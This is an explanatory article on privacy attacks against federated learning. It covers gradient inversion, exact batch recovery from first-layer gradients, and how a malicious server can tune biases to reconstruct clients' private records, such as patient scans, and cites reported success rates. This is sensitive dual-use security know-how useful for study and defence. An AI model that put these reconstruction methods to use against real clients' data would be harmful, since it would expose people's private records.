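# Inference attacks on federated learning and how they differ from poisoning

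## What federated learning shares, and with whom

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. A central server sends the current model to the parties, or clients. Each client trains it for a while on its own records and sends back the resulting changes, which the server combines into an improved model. The name dates from 2016, when *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google) proposed training keyboard and photo models on what people type and photograph without copying any of it to a data centre. By 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple in the QuickType keyboard of iOS 13, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

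Medicine is the other standard case. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) explains that a country may have plenty of patients with a given disease, but their records sit in many separate health systems, and cost, privacy and regulation make them hard to pool. Brain tumour researchers have used federated learning because no single site had enough data.

Clients still send something they compute from their private data. A recipient can try to work back from it to the data, and a client can send something false instead. Both attacks depend on exactly what the clients send.

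### Parameters, loss, gradient and batch

A model here is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as a chest scan, and computes an output, such as the probability of pneumonia. The training data pair inputs with correct answers. A loss function measures the gap between the model's output and the correct answer as a single number, which is high when the model is badly wrong and near zero when it is right. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss.

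The gradient gives the direction of adjustment. It is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Moving every parameter a little way against its entry therefore lowers the loss. Computing this over a whole dataset at every step is slow, so training programs usually take a small random handful of examples at a time, a batch. With θ for the parameters, b for the batch, L(b; θ) for the average loss on it and η for the step size (the "learning rate"), one step is

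θ ← θ − η ∇L(b; θ)

where ∇L is the gradient. Repeating this over many batches is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, the usual way to train a neural network.

A model with one parameter, w, shows how directly the gradient depends on the training data. The model predicts y as w times x, and its loss is the squared error (wx − y)², so its gradient is 2x(wx − y), which contains the record's own values. If w is 1, a record with x = 3 and y = 6 gives a gradient of 2 × 3 × (3 − 6) = −18, and a learning rate of 0.05 moves w up to 1.9, close to the ideal value of 2. Someone who knows w and the gradient still can't recover the record, because there is one equation and two unknowns. But a real network has thousands or millions of parameters, and its gradient gives that many equations about the same few records. Much of the research on inference attacks examines when an attacker can solve them.

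### One round of training

Avent and colleagues break a typical round into five steps. The server picks clients and sends them the current parameters and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data to compute an update. The server then aggregates the updates and applies the result to the shared model before it starts the next round.

The two basic protocols differ in what the client does in the middle. Under federated SGD, or FedSGD, it computes a single gradient at the parameters it has just received, and sends that. Write wₜ for the shared parameters at round t, gₖ for the gradient from client k, nₖ for the number of examples that client holds and n for the total across the participating clients. The server then takes one step along the weighted average:

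wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

McMahan and colleagues had each client treat its entire dataset as one batch. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) presents attacks on a version in which each client draws a smaller batch from its data every round.

Under federated averaging, or FedAvg, the client does much more work before it reports. It splits its data into batches of size B, takes an SGD step on each, and goes through the whole set E times, which makes E × nₖ/B steps in all. A client with 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes takes 300 steps. It ends with its own parameters wᵏₜ₊₁, and the server averages these across clients:

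wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wᵏₜ₊₁

If two hospitals take part, one with 3,000 scans and the other with 1,000, the new model is an average of their parameters, with a weight of three quarters on the first hospital's and one quarter on the second's. A client may send its new parameters or only their difference from wₜ. The server already has wₜ, so both give it the same information, and either counts as the client's update. FedSGD is the special case in which the client takes one step on all its data, so the difference is −η gₖ.

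The extra local work saves bandwidth, since phones compute quickly but upload slowly. McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than synchronized SGD. The 2026 review *Safeguarding biomedical AI* reports that FedAvg is still the baseline method in medical work.

The protocol also matters to an attacker. A FedSGD update is the gradient of one batch at parameters the server knows. In FedAvg, the client takes perhaps hundreds of local steps and sends the server only their sum. The server knows the parameters from which the first step starts, but the client never reveals those from which later steps start.

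### A few organisations or many phones

Cross-silo federated learning, which trains across organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically involves 2 to 100 clients. They are nearly always online, the server can address each by name, and each may take part in every round. For cross-device federated learning, which trains across phones, Avent and colleagues give orders of magnitude: a million to ten billion devices in total, 50 to 5,000 in any one round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. At least 5% of the devices in a round drop out, because the battery runs low or the owner picks up the phone. A given phone will probably take part only once.

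A curious server in a hospital consortium can collect many updates from the same named hospital, all computed from the same records. A server that trains a model across phones may get only one update from each phone, with no lasting identifier. But a phone holds little data, and nearly all of it concerns one person, so almost anything that leaks is about that person.

Organisations sometimes hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop in one city might. Training on such data is called "vertical" federated learning, and the parties usually exchange intermediate results of the computation instead of parameters. Everything above describes the more common "horizontal" kind, in which the parties hold the same facts about different people.

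### Who sees what

In the basic protocols, whoever runs the server sees every client's update separately in every round and knows the parameters the client started from. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Security researchers call a server honest-but-curious if it follows the protocol and analyses everything it receives. A malicious server also changes the model or the protocol so that the clients' updates reveal more.

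A client sees less, but more than one might expect. It never receives another client's update. It does receive the shared model at the start of each round in which it takes part, and two successive models are enough for a subtraction. Under FedAvg the change between them is

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(wᵏₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

A client that knows its share nₖ/n can subtract its own term from that sum, which leaves the combined update of all the other clients. Melis and colleagues built their attacks on this step. With only two clients, the remainder is the other client's update, up to a known factor. With ten hospitals, it is a sum over nine, so an attacker may be able to infer that some hospital's data had a certain feature but not which hospital's. A phone that takes part only once can't do this, because it receives only one model and has no second one to compare it with.

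Other people see the model without taking part in training. Engineers may have access to a series of intermediate versions. The finished model may go out to hundreds of millions of phones, and an attacker with full control of one phone can read all the model's parameters. In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit asks organisations to assess the risk from an attacker who observes gradients, a single client's update or the model's changes over time, or who manipulates the model.

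### The assumption that local data are private data

The usual argument for federated learning is that data stay private because they never leave their owner. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) write in the background section of *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* that model updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users", although their introduction lists gradient leakage among the threats. *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* (2026) notes that promoters advertise the method as privacy enhancing, and that the European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for sharing health data across borders, is testing a federated model.

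McMahan and colleagues argued that an update is the minimum needed to improve one particular model, that the server can delete it after use, and that the server doesn't need the sender's identity. All this is reasonable if the server's operator can be trusted. They also argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim follows from the data processing inequality, but it is weak reassurance because an update containing all of the raw data would satisfy it.

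An update can also be large enough to hold the data it was computed from. One of the networks in the same paper, which reads handwritten digits, has 1,663,370 parameters, and each digit is an image of 784 pixels. A gradient computed from a single digit therefore has more than 2,000 numbers for every pixel. Many of those numbers may be redundant, so this doesn't prove that anyone can recover the image, but it does show that an update need not be a coarse summary of the data.

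A footnote in the 2016 paper gives an example of complete leakage. Suppose the model's input is a list of which vocabulary words a message contains, with a zero for each absent word. A parameter attached to an absent word has no effect on the output, so its entry in the gradient is zero. The non-zero entries show exactly which words the user typed. McMahan and colleagues thought the summed gradients of a dense image network would be a harder target, "though attacks are still possible".

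Avent and colleagues, several of them from the same Google group, later conceded that the basic scheme offers "no formal guarantee of privacy". The European Data Protection Supervisor and its Spanish counterpart similarly warn against assuming that the exchanged data are anonymous in the European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025). They also write that reconstructing the original data will in most cases not be possible, and that the difficulty depends on the set-up. Anonymity is therefore not guaranteed, but how often it fails in practice is an empirical question that depends on details such as the batch size, the protocol and the honesty of the server.

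### Inference attacks and poisoning

An inference attack is an attempt to learn private information about the training data from what federated learning exposes. Suppose a hospital computes an update from a batch that includes one patient's scan, and someone at the server uses the update to work out what the scan looked like. This is a reconstruction attack, which Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) call gradient inversion in *SoK*, their review of such attacks. Other inference attacks reveal less: membership inference shows only whether a particular record was in the data, and property inference shows some general fact about a client's data that the model was never meant to predict.

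Poisoning means sending corrupted data or updates so that the shared model fails or misbehaves. Suppose a hospital in a consortium, or an intruder on its computers, sends a false update that pushes the model's parameters towards higher loss. The server averages it with the other updates, and every hospital gets back a model that reads scans less well. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes inference attacks on predictive models as breaches of privacy, and poisoning as a threat to a system's availability (whether it works) and integrity (whether its outputs are right).

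A poisoned model shows its damage in lost accuracy or in planted errors. Reconstruction needs a different yardstick, because an attacker may recover a scan perfectly, blurrily or hardly at all. Researchers compare the recovered data with the original and report a similarity score, most often one of these:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), for images, compares two pictures pixel by pixel and is measured in decibels. Higher means closer: with pixel values between 0 and 1, an average squared error of 0.01 gives 20 dB and an error of 0.001 gives 30 dB.
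- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), also for images, compares the internal responses of an image-recognition network to the two pictures. Lower means closer, and identical pictures score 0. It tracks human judgement better than PSNR, which can mark down a perfectly recognisable face for sitting a few pixels to the left.
- ROUGE, for text, counts the overlap between the recovered and the original wording, from 0 for none to 1 for full overlap. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest run of words that appear in the same order in both, gaps allowed.

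## Exact recovery from the gradients of the first layer

The gradient of the one-parameter model described earlier is a single number, which is not enough to determine the record. Most models also add an adjustable constant, the bias. With the prediction wx + b, the gradient entry for w is 2x(wx + b − y) and the entry for b is 2(wx + b − y), so the first is x times the second. For the same record as before, x = 3 and y = 6, with w = 1 and b = 0, the entries are −18 and −6. The attacker divides the first by the second to get x = 3 and, knowing w and b, can then solve for y = 6.

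The same division recovers entire images from a common type of neural network. For years exact recovery worked reliably for only one record at a time, but since 2024 researchers have extended it to whole batches without interfering in the training.

### The ratio of two gradients

A fully connected layer consists of many units, or neurons, each of which takes in the whole input. Neuron j has one weight per input value, the list wⱼ, and a bias bⱼ. It multiplies each input value by its weight and adds up the products and the bias:

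zⱼ = wⱼ · x + bⱼ

The neuron then outputs zⱼ if zⱼ is positive and zero otherwise. This function, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), is very common. A neuron "fires" for a record if zⱼ is positive.

Let cⱼ be the rate at which the loss rises with zⱼ. The bias adds directly to zⱼ, so its gradient is cⱼ. Each weight adds to zⱼ in proportion to the input value it multiplies, so the gradient for the whole list of weights is cⱼ times x. Therefore

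(gradient for wⱼ) / (gradient for bⱼ) = cⱼx / cⱼ = x

The unknown cⱼ cancels, so the attacker needs neither the label nor the later layers. One neuron is enough if its bias gradient isn't zero. *Inverting Gradients* (2020), by Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, proves that a single input can always be recovered this way if the network has a fully connected layer with biases and only other fully connected layers come before it. For a fully connected layer deep inside any other network, the ratio gives that layer's input, a processed version of the record.

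*Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks* (2023) proposes removing the biases from all fully connected layers, so that the attacker has no bias gradient to divide by. But the weight gradient is still c times x, so the attacker has every pixel of the image up to one common factor and can easily rescale the image to a normal range of brightness.

### How a batch mixes records and ReLU separates them

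A FedSGD client sends the average gradient over a batch. Write cᵢⱼ for the value of c that record i produces at neuron j, with the division by the batch size already included. Then

gradient for wⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ xᵢ

gradient for bⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ

The ratio is now a mixture of records. The shares in the mixture add up to one, but some can be negative, because a higher output from the neuron may reduce the loss on one record and increase it on another. The mixture usually isn't a valid image.

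However, if the neuron doesn't fire for a record, that record has c = 0, since a small change in z leaves the neuron's output at zero. The record then drops out of both sums. If the neuron fires for only one record in the batch, each sum has one term left and the ratio again gives that record exactly.

Take a batch of two records, (2, 1) and (1, 3). Neuron A has weights (1, −1) and bias 0, so it fires for the first record, where z is 1, but not for the second, where z is −2. Suppose c is −0.3 for the first record. The weight gradient is then (−0.6, −0.3) and the bias gradient is −0.3. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2, 1), which is the first record.

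Neuron B has weights (1, 1) and fires for both records, with c = 0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Its weight gradient is 0.2 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 3) = (0.5, 0.5) and its bias gradient is 0.3. The ratio is about (1.67, 1.67), which matches neither record. The attacker already has the first record from neuron A and knows the model, so it can run (2, 1) through the model and find that this record contributed (0.4, 0.2) to neuron B's weight gradient and 0.2 to its bias gradient. Subtracting these leaves (0.1, 0.3) and 0.1, and their ratio is the second record, (1, 3).

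The kind of isolation seen at neuron A happens often in ordinary networks. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, tested batches of 100 records on a first layer of 1,000 neurons with random starting weights. Without altering anything, they could recover some records exactly: 20 to 22% of the ImageNet photographs, 20 to 26% of the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs, and only 4 to 6% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. For film reviews, the share was 90% in a batch of 20, 25% in a batch of 100 and 13% in a batch of 200. Records remained recoverable during training, with the share rising from 5% to 17% on MNIST and staying between 19 and 27% on CIFAR-10 over 30 passes through the data.

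*Fidel* (2021) reports the same effect for batches of ten, including in the first fully connected layer of an image network whose earlier layers are not fully connected. It also reports that dropout, the common practice of switching off random neurons during training, makes isolation more likely.

These rates are surprisingly high. If every neuron fired for each record independently with probability one half, the chance that a given neuron fired for exactly one record in 100 would be about 10⁻²⁸. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, explain that real data behave differently because the images in a batch share a large common component, their average. Neurons whose weights align with that average fire for almost every image, while those whose weights oppose it fire only for images unlike the rest.

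### Only records on the outside can be isolated

Geometry limits which records a method can recover through isolation alone. A neuron fires for records on one side of the flat boundary w · x + b = 0. With two input values, this boundary is a straight line, which can separate one record from all the others only if that record is at a corner of their convex hull. The convex hull is the region that a rubber band would enclose if it were stretched around all the records, plotted as pins on a board.

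Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, turned this into a bound: from one gradient, an attack that only isolates records can recover at most as many as the hull has corners. They then worked out how the expected number of corners grows for n random records with d input values each:

- If the records lie uniformly in a ball, it grows at most like n^((d−1)/(d+1)).
- If they lie uniformly in a cube, it grows at most like (log n)^(d−1).
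- If they follow a standard normal distribution, it grows at most like (log n)^((d−1)/2).

For example, when records have three input values and lie in a ball, the bound grows like the square root of n, so a batch four times as large has only about twice as many corners. In all three cases, for a fixed d, the recoverable share of the batch falls towards zero as the batch grows.

The bound matters most for tables with few columns, such as many clinical and financial records, where an average patient or customer sits in the middle of the cloud. It matters much less for images. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and in a batch of 100, each photograph is a corner unless it is an exact blend of the others. So the passive rate of 20 to 26% on CIFAR-10 reflects a shortage of neurons with suitable boundaries. A malicious server can supply better ones, for instance with the "trap weights"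 of Boenisch and colleagues, or move the boundaries over several rounds, as Diana and colleagues do.

### Factoring the gradient

*SPEAR* (2024), by Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, doesn't require isolated records, so the hull bound doesn't apply to it. The attacker passively observes one client's gradient.

Write the first layer's weight gradient as a matrix G with one row per neuron and one column per input value. The sums above then become

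G = C X

where X has one row per record and C holds the values of c, with one row per neuron and one column per record. Suppose the batch has 20 records. Every row of G is then a mixture of the same 20 rows, and in the language of linear algebra G has rank 20. The attacker can therefore read the batch size from G.

A standard procedure, the singular value decomposition, splits G into a product L R in which L has the shape of C and R the shape of X. Many such splits exist, and the procedure almost certainly won't return the true one. But if C and X have full rank, exactly one invertible matrix Q turns one split into the other:

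C = L Q and X = Q⁻¹ R

For 20 CIFAR-10 images the problem shrinks from 61,440 unknown pixel values to the 400 entries of Q.

Q can be recognised from the zeros that ReLU produces in C, which make up about half of its entries in a network with random starting weights. If 19 neurons don't fire for one of the 20 records, that record's column of C is zero in those 19 rows, so the matching column q of Q satisfies 19 equations of the form (row of L) · q = 0. Since q has 20 unknowns, these equations determine it up to scale if they are independent.

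The attacker doesn't know which neurons failed to fire, so the algorithm draws 19 rows of L at random, solves for q and tests the answer. If q is right, L q is a column of C and about half its entries are zero, whereas a wrong q gives a mixture of several columns with far fewer zeros. Once the algorithm has enough promising candidates, it uses the bias gradient to determine their scales. Finally, it compares the zeros in C with the neurons that the recovered records would cause to fire. The two patterns normally match perfectly only for the right records.

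*SPEAR* reports recovering 99% of batches exactly, up to rounding, on each of four image collections, using batches of 20 images and a layer of only 200 neurons. Each batch took less than three minutes, and the images were as large as 720 × 720 pixels. On smaller ImageNet images, its average PSNR was 124 dB, compared with about 20 dB for an earlier attack that searches for images with a matching gradient. It also recovered batches of 16 rows from Adult, a table of census records.

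The method's weakness is that it draws neurons at random. The chance that 19 random neurons all fail to fire for a given record is one in 2¹⁹, and each further record in the batch roughly halves it. A batch of 16 takes about 180,000 draws on average. In the 200-neuron network, the success rate fell from 99% of batches at 20 records to 63% at 24, even with two billion draws allowed. The practical limit is around 25 records, unless a rough reconstruction from another attack guides the draws. In a small trial with such guidance and 2,000 neurons, the method recovered six of ten batches of 100 records.

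*SPEAR++* (2025), by Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, replaces the draws with a directed search for a q that makes L q contain as many zeros as possible. The number of zeros has no slope for a search to follow, so the program instead minimises the sum of the absolute values in L q while holding the length of q at one. It repeats this from a million random starting points. The underlying problem is called sparsely-used dictionary learning, and efficient methods for it already existed.

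The largest batch that can be recovered now depends mainly on the width of the layer. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 neurons, *SPEAR++* recovered every batch of 65 records, 41% of batches of 100 and none of 150. With 4,000 neurons, it recovered every batch of 150 and either 7% or 77% of batches of 210, depending on the search program. A wide first layer, which a designer might choose purely for accuracy, therefore exposes larger batches.

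### Subtracting what is already known

In September 2026 Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi returned to simple isolation and added the subtraction step from the example of neurons A and B, repeated for as long as it yields anything new. Each pass has four steps:

1. Divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient at every neuron, which gives one candidate record per neuron.
2. Merge identical candidates, since several neurons often isolate the same record.
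3. Check each candidate and work out its label.
4. Compute the gradient that the confirmed records would produce on their own, and subtract it from what remains.

If a neuron fired for three records and two are already known, subtracting their contributions from its gradient leaves only the third record's contribution. Subtraction also gets around the hull bound, because removing the outermost records shrinks the convex hull and turns some interior records into corners.

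The check is essential because subtracting a false record would corrupt every later step. Since the server owns the model, it can compute the bias gradient that the candidate would produce under each possible label at the neurons it came from. It then compares each result with the bias gradient still unexplained at those neurons. A genuine record matches exactly for its true label, while a mixture of records matches for no label. A match therefore gives the attacker both the label and strong evidence that the record is real, without access to the client's data. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that every recovered record had the correct label.

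The attack borrows its idea from erasure codes, which let a receiver rebuild a message when parts of the transmission go missing. In one family, Luby transform codes, the sender transmits many check bits, each of which combines a random selection of message bits. The receiver finds a check bit that covers only one message bit, reads that message bit, removes it from all the other check bits, and repeats. In the attack, the client's records correspond to the message bits and the neurons to the check bits.

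With the right mix of selections, these codes provably need only slightly more check bits than message bits to recover everything with high probability. This guarantee doesn't carry over to gradients because it assumes random selections, whereas here the data and the weights determine which neurons fire for which records. How well the attack works therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### How much the subtraction recovers

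Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested a two-layer network with random starting weights and 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The table gives the average share of a batch that a passive observer recovered exactly from one FedSGD gradient.

| Data | 64 records | 128 records | 256 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
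| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| HARUS (phone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The paper's attack recovered 94 to 100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 records, a large improvement on the roughly 20% that isolation alone recovered at 100 records. At 128 records, only ImageNet and CIFAR-100 reach that range, so the paper's introduction is too broad in giving it for image benchmarks in general. On MNIST, the attack recovered about two of 128 digits.

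The steep falls occur because the process stalls. In one batch of 256, five passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records, after which every remaining neuron fired either for no unknown record or for at least two. The attack stopped with 61 records, or 24% of the batch. It recovered unusual images first, often darker than the rest, because they make rarely firing neurons fire. If the same holds for medical data, patients with unusual records are the most exposed.

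It is hard to say whether subtraction outperforms SPEAR++. At the same width on CIFAR-10, SPEAR++ recovered every batch of 65 in full, and subtraction recovered 99.4% of the records in batches of 64. For larger batches, one paper reports how many complete batches were recovered and the other reports how many records. SPEAR++ reached batches of 150 records with 4,000 neurons, a width for which Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi give no results.

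A malicious server can keep the process from stalling by changing the model before it sends it out. The theory of Luby codes prescribes how many check bits should cover one message bit, how many two, and so on. In the ideal version, half of them cover two and a sixth cover three. The server can imitate a practical variant of this mix mainly by adjusting the first layer's biases, since a lower bias makes a neuron fire for fewer records. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi propose two ways to set them:

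- *Soliton-Free* needs no data. It assumes that the input values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are nearly independent, and calculates from this how often a neuron will fire at a given bias.
- *Soliton-Data* uses one batch of similar data from another source. If a neuron should fire for five records, the server puts its threshold between the fifth and sixth strongest responses in that batch.

Soliton-Free recovered 98% of the records in ImageNet batches of 300, compared with 12% for a passive observer. On the motion-sensor data, which fit its assumptions poorly, it recovered only 11% at that batch size, compared with 9% for a passive observer. Soliton-Data recovered every record in motion-sensor batches of up to 512. On CIFAR-10, it recovered 99% of the records in batches of 350 and 47% in batches of 1,024. Trap weights helped less, even with the subtraction added. In CIFAR-10 batches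 of 256, they recovered 40% of the records, compared with 22% for a passive observer and 99.9% for Soliton-Data.

All these results require a network that begins with a fully connected layer followed by ReLU, and the label check assumes cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification. The server must also see one client's gradient for a single batch, as in FedSGD. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg to future work, although *SPEAR++* reports good reconstructions from some FedAvg updates. Their passive tests used random starting weights, which represent the first round of training better than later rounds. The tests also used 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps rounding errors small through repeated subtraction, while training commonly uses 32 bits or fewer.

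Unlike most image models, networks for tabular data often begin with a fully connected layer. A hospital that sends FedSGD gradients computed on small batches from such a network should assume that the server can recover some of its rows exactly, and perhaps all of them.

### Convolutional layers and other activation functions

Image networks usually start with convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each weight acts at many positions, so its gradient is a sum over all of them and the simple ratio doesn't work. Many of these networks have fully connected layers further on, where the attacks recover the layer's input, a list of features computed from the image. The attacker must then work back from features to pixels, and this step is not exact. When *SPEAR* attacked VGG16, a well-known image network, in batches of 16, the recovered features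 were almost perfect, but the final images had an LPIPS of 0.36, compared with 0.56 for the older search attack.

*Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works backwards through the convolutional layers by solving linear equations. For a single image, the gradient of each filter weight gives one equation about the layer's input. A 32 × 32 input has 1,024 unknown values and each 5 × 5 filter gives 25 equations, so recovering the input from these gradients alone requires at least 41 filters.

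For batches, the attack begins at the last layer, which has one neuron per class. If there are many more classes than images, a single image tends to dominate each neuron's gradient, and dividing the neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives approximately that image's features. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the attack reconstructed all 8 images in a batch of 8, 15 of 16, 24 of 32 and 32 of 48. This version requires activation functions that the attacker can reverse. ReLU, which makes the attacks on the first layer possible, blocks this one because it turns every negative value into zero.

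A different extension does not need zeros. In the example above, neuron B's ratio of (1.67, 1.67) lies on the straight line through the two records, (2, 1) and (1, 3), because the shares in the mixture add up to one. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses the general form of this fact. Whatever the activation function, all the ratios from a fully connected layer lie in the affine hull of the layer's inputs, which is the smallest flat space that contains them. With enough neurons, an attacker can work out that space and then look for the records inside it or close to it.

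The benefit depends on the network. For 128 small photographs and a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, the constraint gave an LPIPS of 0.09, compared with 0.27 for the best earlier attack tested. With an ordinary ReLU on the same photographs, it did much worse than that attack, 0.66 against 0.28, because too few neurons in the second layer fired to determine the space there. Even when the constraint works, it only narrows down where the records can be, so the attacker still has to search for them by comparing gradients.

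## Reconstruction by searching for data that match the gradient

Exact recovery works best when a network begins with a fully connected layer, but most image networks don't. Gradient matching doesn't require one. The attacker guesses the client's data, computes the gradient that the guess would have produced, and adjusts the guess until its gradient matches the client's. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) established the standard form of the method, and most later attacks on image models are variations on it.

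### From random noise to a training image

The attacker is typically an honest-but-curious server. It holds the model's parameters θ and a client's FedSGD gradient g, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fill an image x′ and a label y′ with random numbers.
2. Run x′ through the model and compute the gradient that a client would send for x′ and y′.
3. Measure the squared distance D between this gradient and g.
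4. Change x′ and y′ slightly in the direction that reduces D, and go back to step 2.

Written as a formula, the attacker looks for the x′ and y′ that minimise

D = ‖∇L(x′, y′; θ) − g‖²

Ordinary training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the parameters, whereas this search keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the data.

The model wx + b from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. With w = 1 and b = 0, the record x = 3, y = 6 gives the gradient (−18, −6). If the attacker starts from the guess (2, 4), the guess gives the gradient (−8, −4), so D is 10² + 2² = 104. One step of gradient descent with step size 0.01 moves the guess to (1.92, 4.88) and lowers D to 44. Another step lowers it to 16. D reaches zero only at the true record, (3, 6).

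Step 2 requires the model's exact parameters, because the same image gives a different gradient when the parameters are different. The server has them because it sent them to the client, but an outsider who intercepts only the update does not.

The model must also be twice differentiable, because D already contains the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, and step 4 differentiates D with respect to the pixels. ReLU is poorly suited to this because its slope is either 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, in the ResNet-56 they attacked, which had random starting weights. They also removed the strides, the jumps by which convolutional filters shrink a picture.

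Zhu and colleagues reconstructed digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces with a mean squared error below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier attack by Melis and colleagues. An error of 0.03 is only about 15 dB of PSNR, but Zhu and colleagues describe the final images as almost identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels. The search took up to 1,200 iterations, and faces needed more than digits on a plain background.

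Batches were harder to reconstruct than single images because the order of the images doesn't affect their average gradient. Eight images can be arranged in 40,320 orders, and the search tends to switch between them. Zhu and colleagues got it to converge by adjusting one image at a time. Even so, the attack worked only for batches of up to eight images and for images of up to 64 × 64 pixels.

### Labels leak first

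Searching for the image and the label together often ends with the wrong label. In *iDLG*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) found that the original method recovered the correct label 90% of the time for MNIST digits, 83% for CIFAR-100 and 79% for faces. They also showed that the attacker doesn't need to search for the label when the gradient comes from a single record.

The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class, and the model turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Differentiating it with respect to the score of class i gives

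- pᵢ − 1 if i is the true class
- pᵢ if it is any other class

Each bias in the last layer adds directly to one class's score, so with cross-entropy loss its gradient is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if it is the true class. If the model predicts probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the true class is class 2, the bias gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, only the true class can have a negative entry.

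The attacker can also find the label without using biases. The weight gradient for each class is the same number times the layer's input, and that input is never negative after a ReLU or a sigmoid, so the weight gradients keep the sign of that number. The rule works at any stage of training, and it found the correct label every time in 1,000 runs on each of the three datasets. Knowing the label also shortens the search. In one example with a face, the search needed 90 iterations to reach a quality that had previously taken 200.

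In a batch's average gradient, the entry for a class is the average predicted probability of that class minus the share of the batch that belongs to that class. If two records have the predictions above and both belong to class 2, their average gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), the same as for one record, so the signs don't show how often a class occurs. If one record belongs to class 1 and the other to class 2, the average is (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and class 1 has a positive entry although it is in the batch. The attacker could calculate the shares from the average probabilities, but those depend on the private images. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule needs a separate gradient for every record.

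Many later attacks assume that the attacker has the labels, but even then reconstruction is worse when a batch contains several images of the same class. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, reconstructed batches of four CIFAR-10 photographs with the labels given. The average PSNR was 22.0 dB when all four labels differed, 18.4 dB when three were the same and 14.0 dB when all four were. Images of one class produce similar gradients, so the attacker can't easily work out which image contributed which part of the batch's gradient. Tests that use only batches of distinct classes, as some of those in *Inverting Gradients* do, therefore make the attack look more effective than it is when classes repeat.

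### Direction, smoothness and batch statistics

Geiping and colleagues, who wrote *Inverting Gradients*, changed how the attacker measures the match. A gradient has a length and a direction. The length mainly reflects how well the model already fits the record, and it shrinks as training goes on. The direction carries more information about the content. Their attack therefore ignores length and minimises

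1 − cos(∇L(x′, y; θ), g) + α TV(x′)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and a larger weight α pushes the search more strongly towards smooth pictures over speckled ones. This assumes the private data are smooth, which is reasonable for photographs but not for table rows.

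They also replaced L-BFGS, the optimiser Zhu and colleagues had used, with Adam. L-BFGS estimates how slopes change, so it works poorly with the kinks in ReLU. Adam uses only the slopes themselves.

On a trained ResNet-18 and ten CIFAR-10 images, the full attack reached 20.1 dB. It reached 15.1 dB with squared distance instead of the cosine, and only 5.1 dB with L-BFGS instead of Adam. Removing total variation lowered the result by just 0.2 dB, so the smoothness term hardly mattered in this test. The older attack by Zhu and colleagues was still far better on the small, smooth, untrained kind of network it was designed for, reaching 46 dB against 18 dB for the newer attack. On a trained ResNet, the older attack reached 7 dB and the newer one 14 dB.

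The attack also reconstructed recognisable ImageNet photographs from the gradients of a trained ResNet-152, but the quality varied widely. Two photographs of tench came out clearly, while one of a black swan was almost completely lost. Some reconstructions took on features typical of the class, such as bluer feathers on a capercaillie, and animals often appeared in a different part of the picture from the original.

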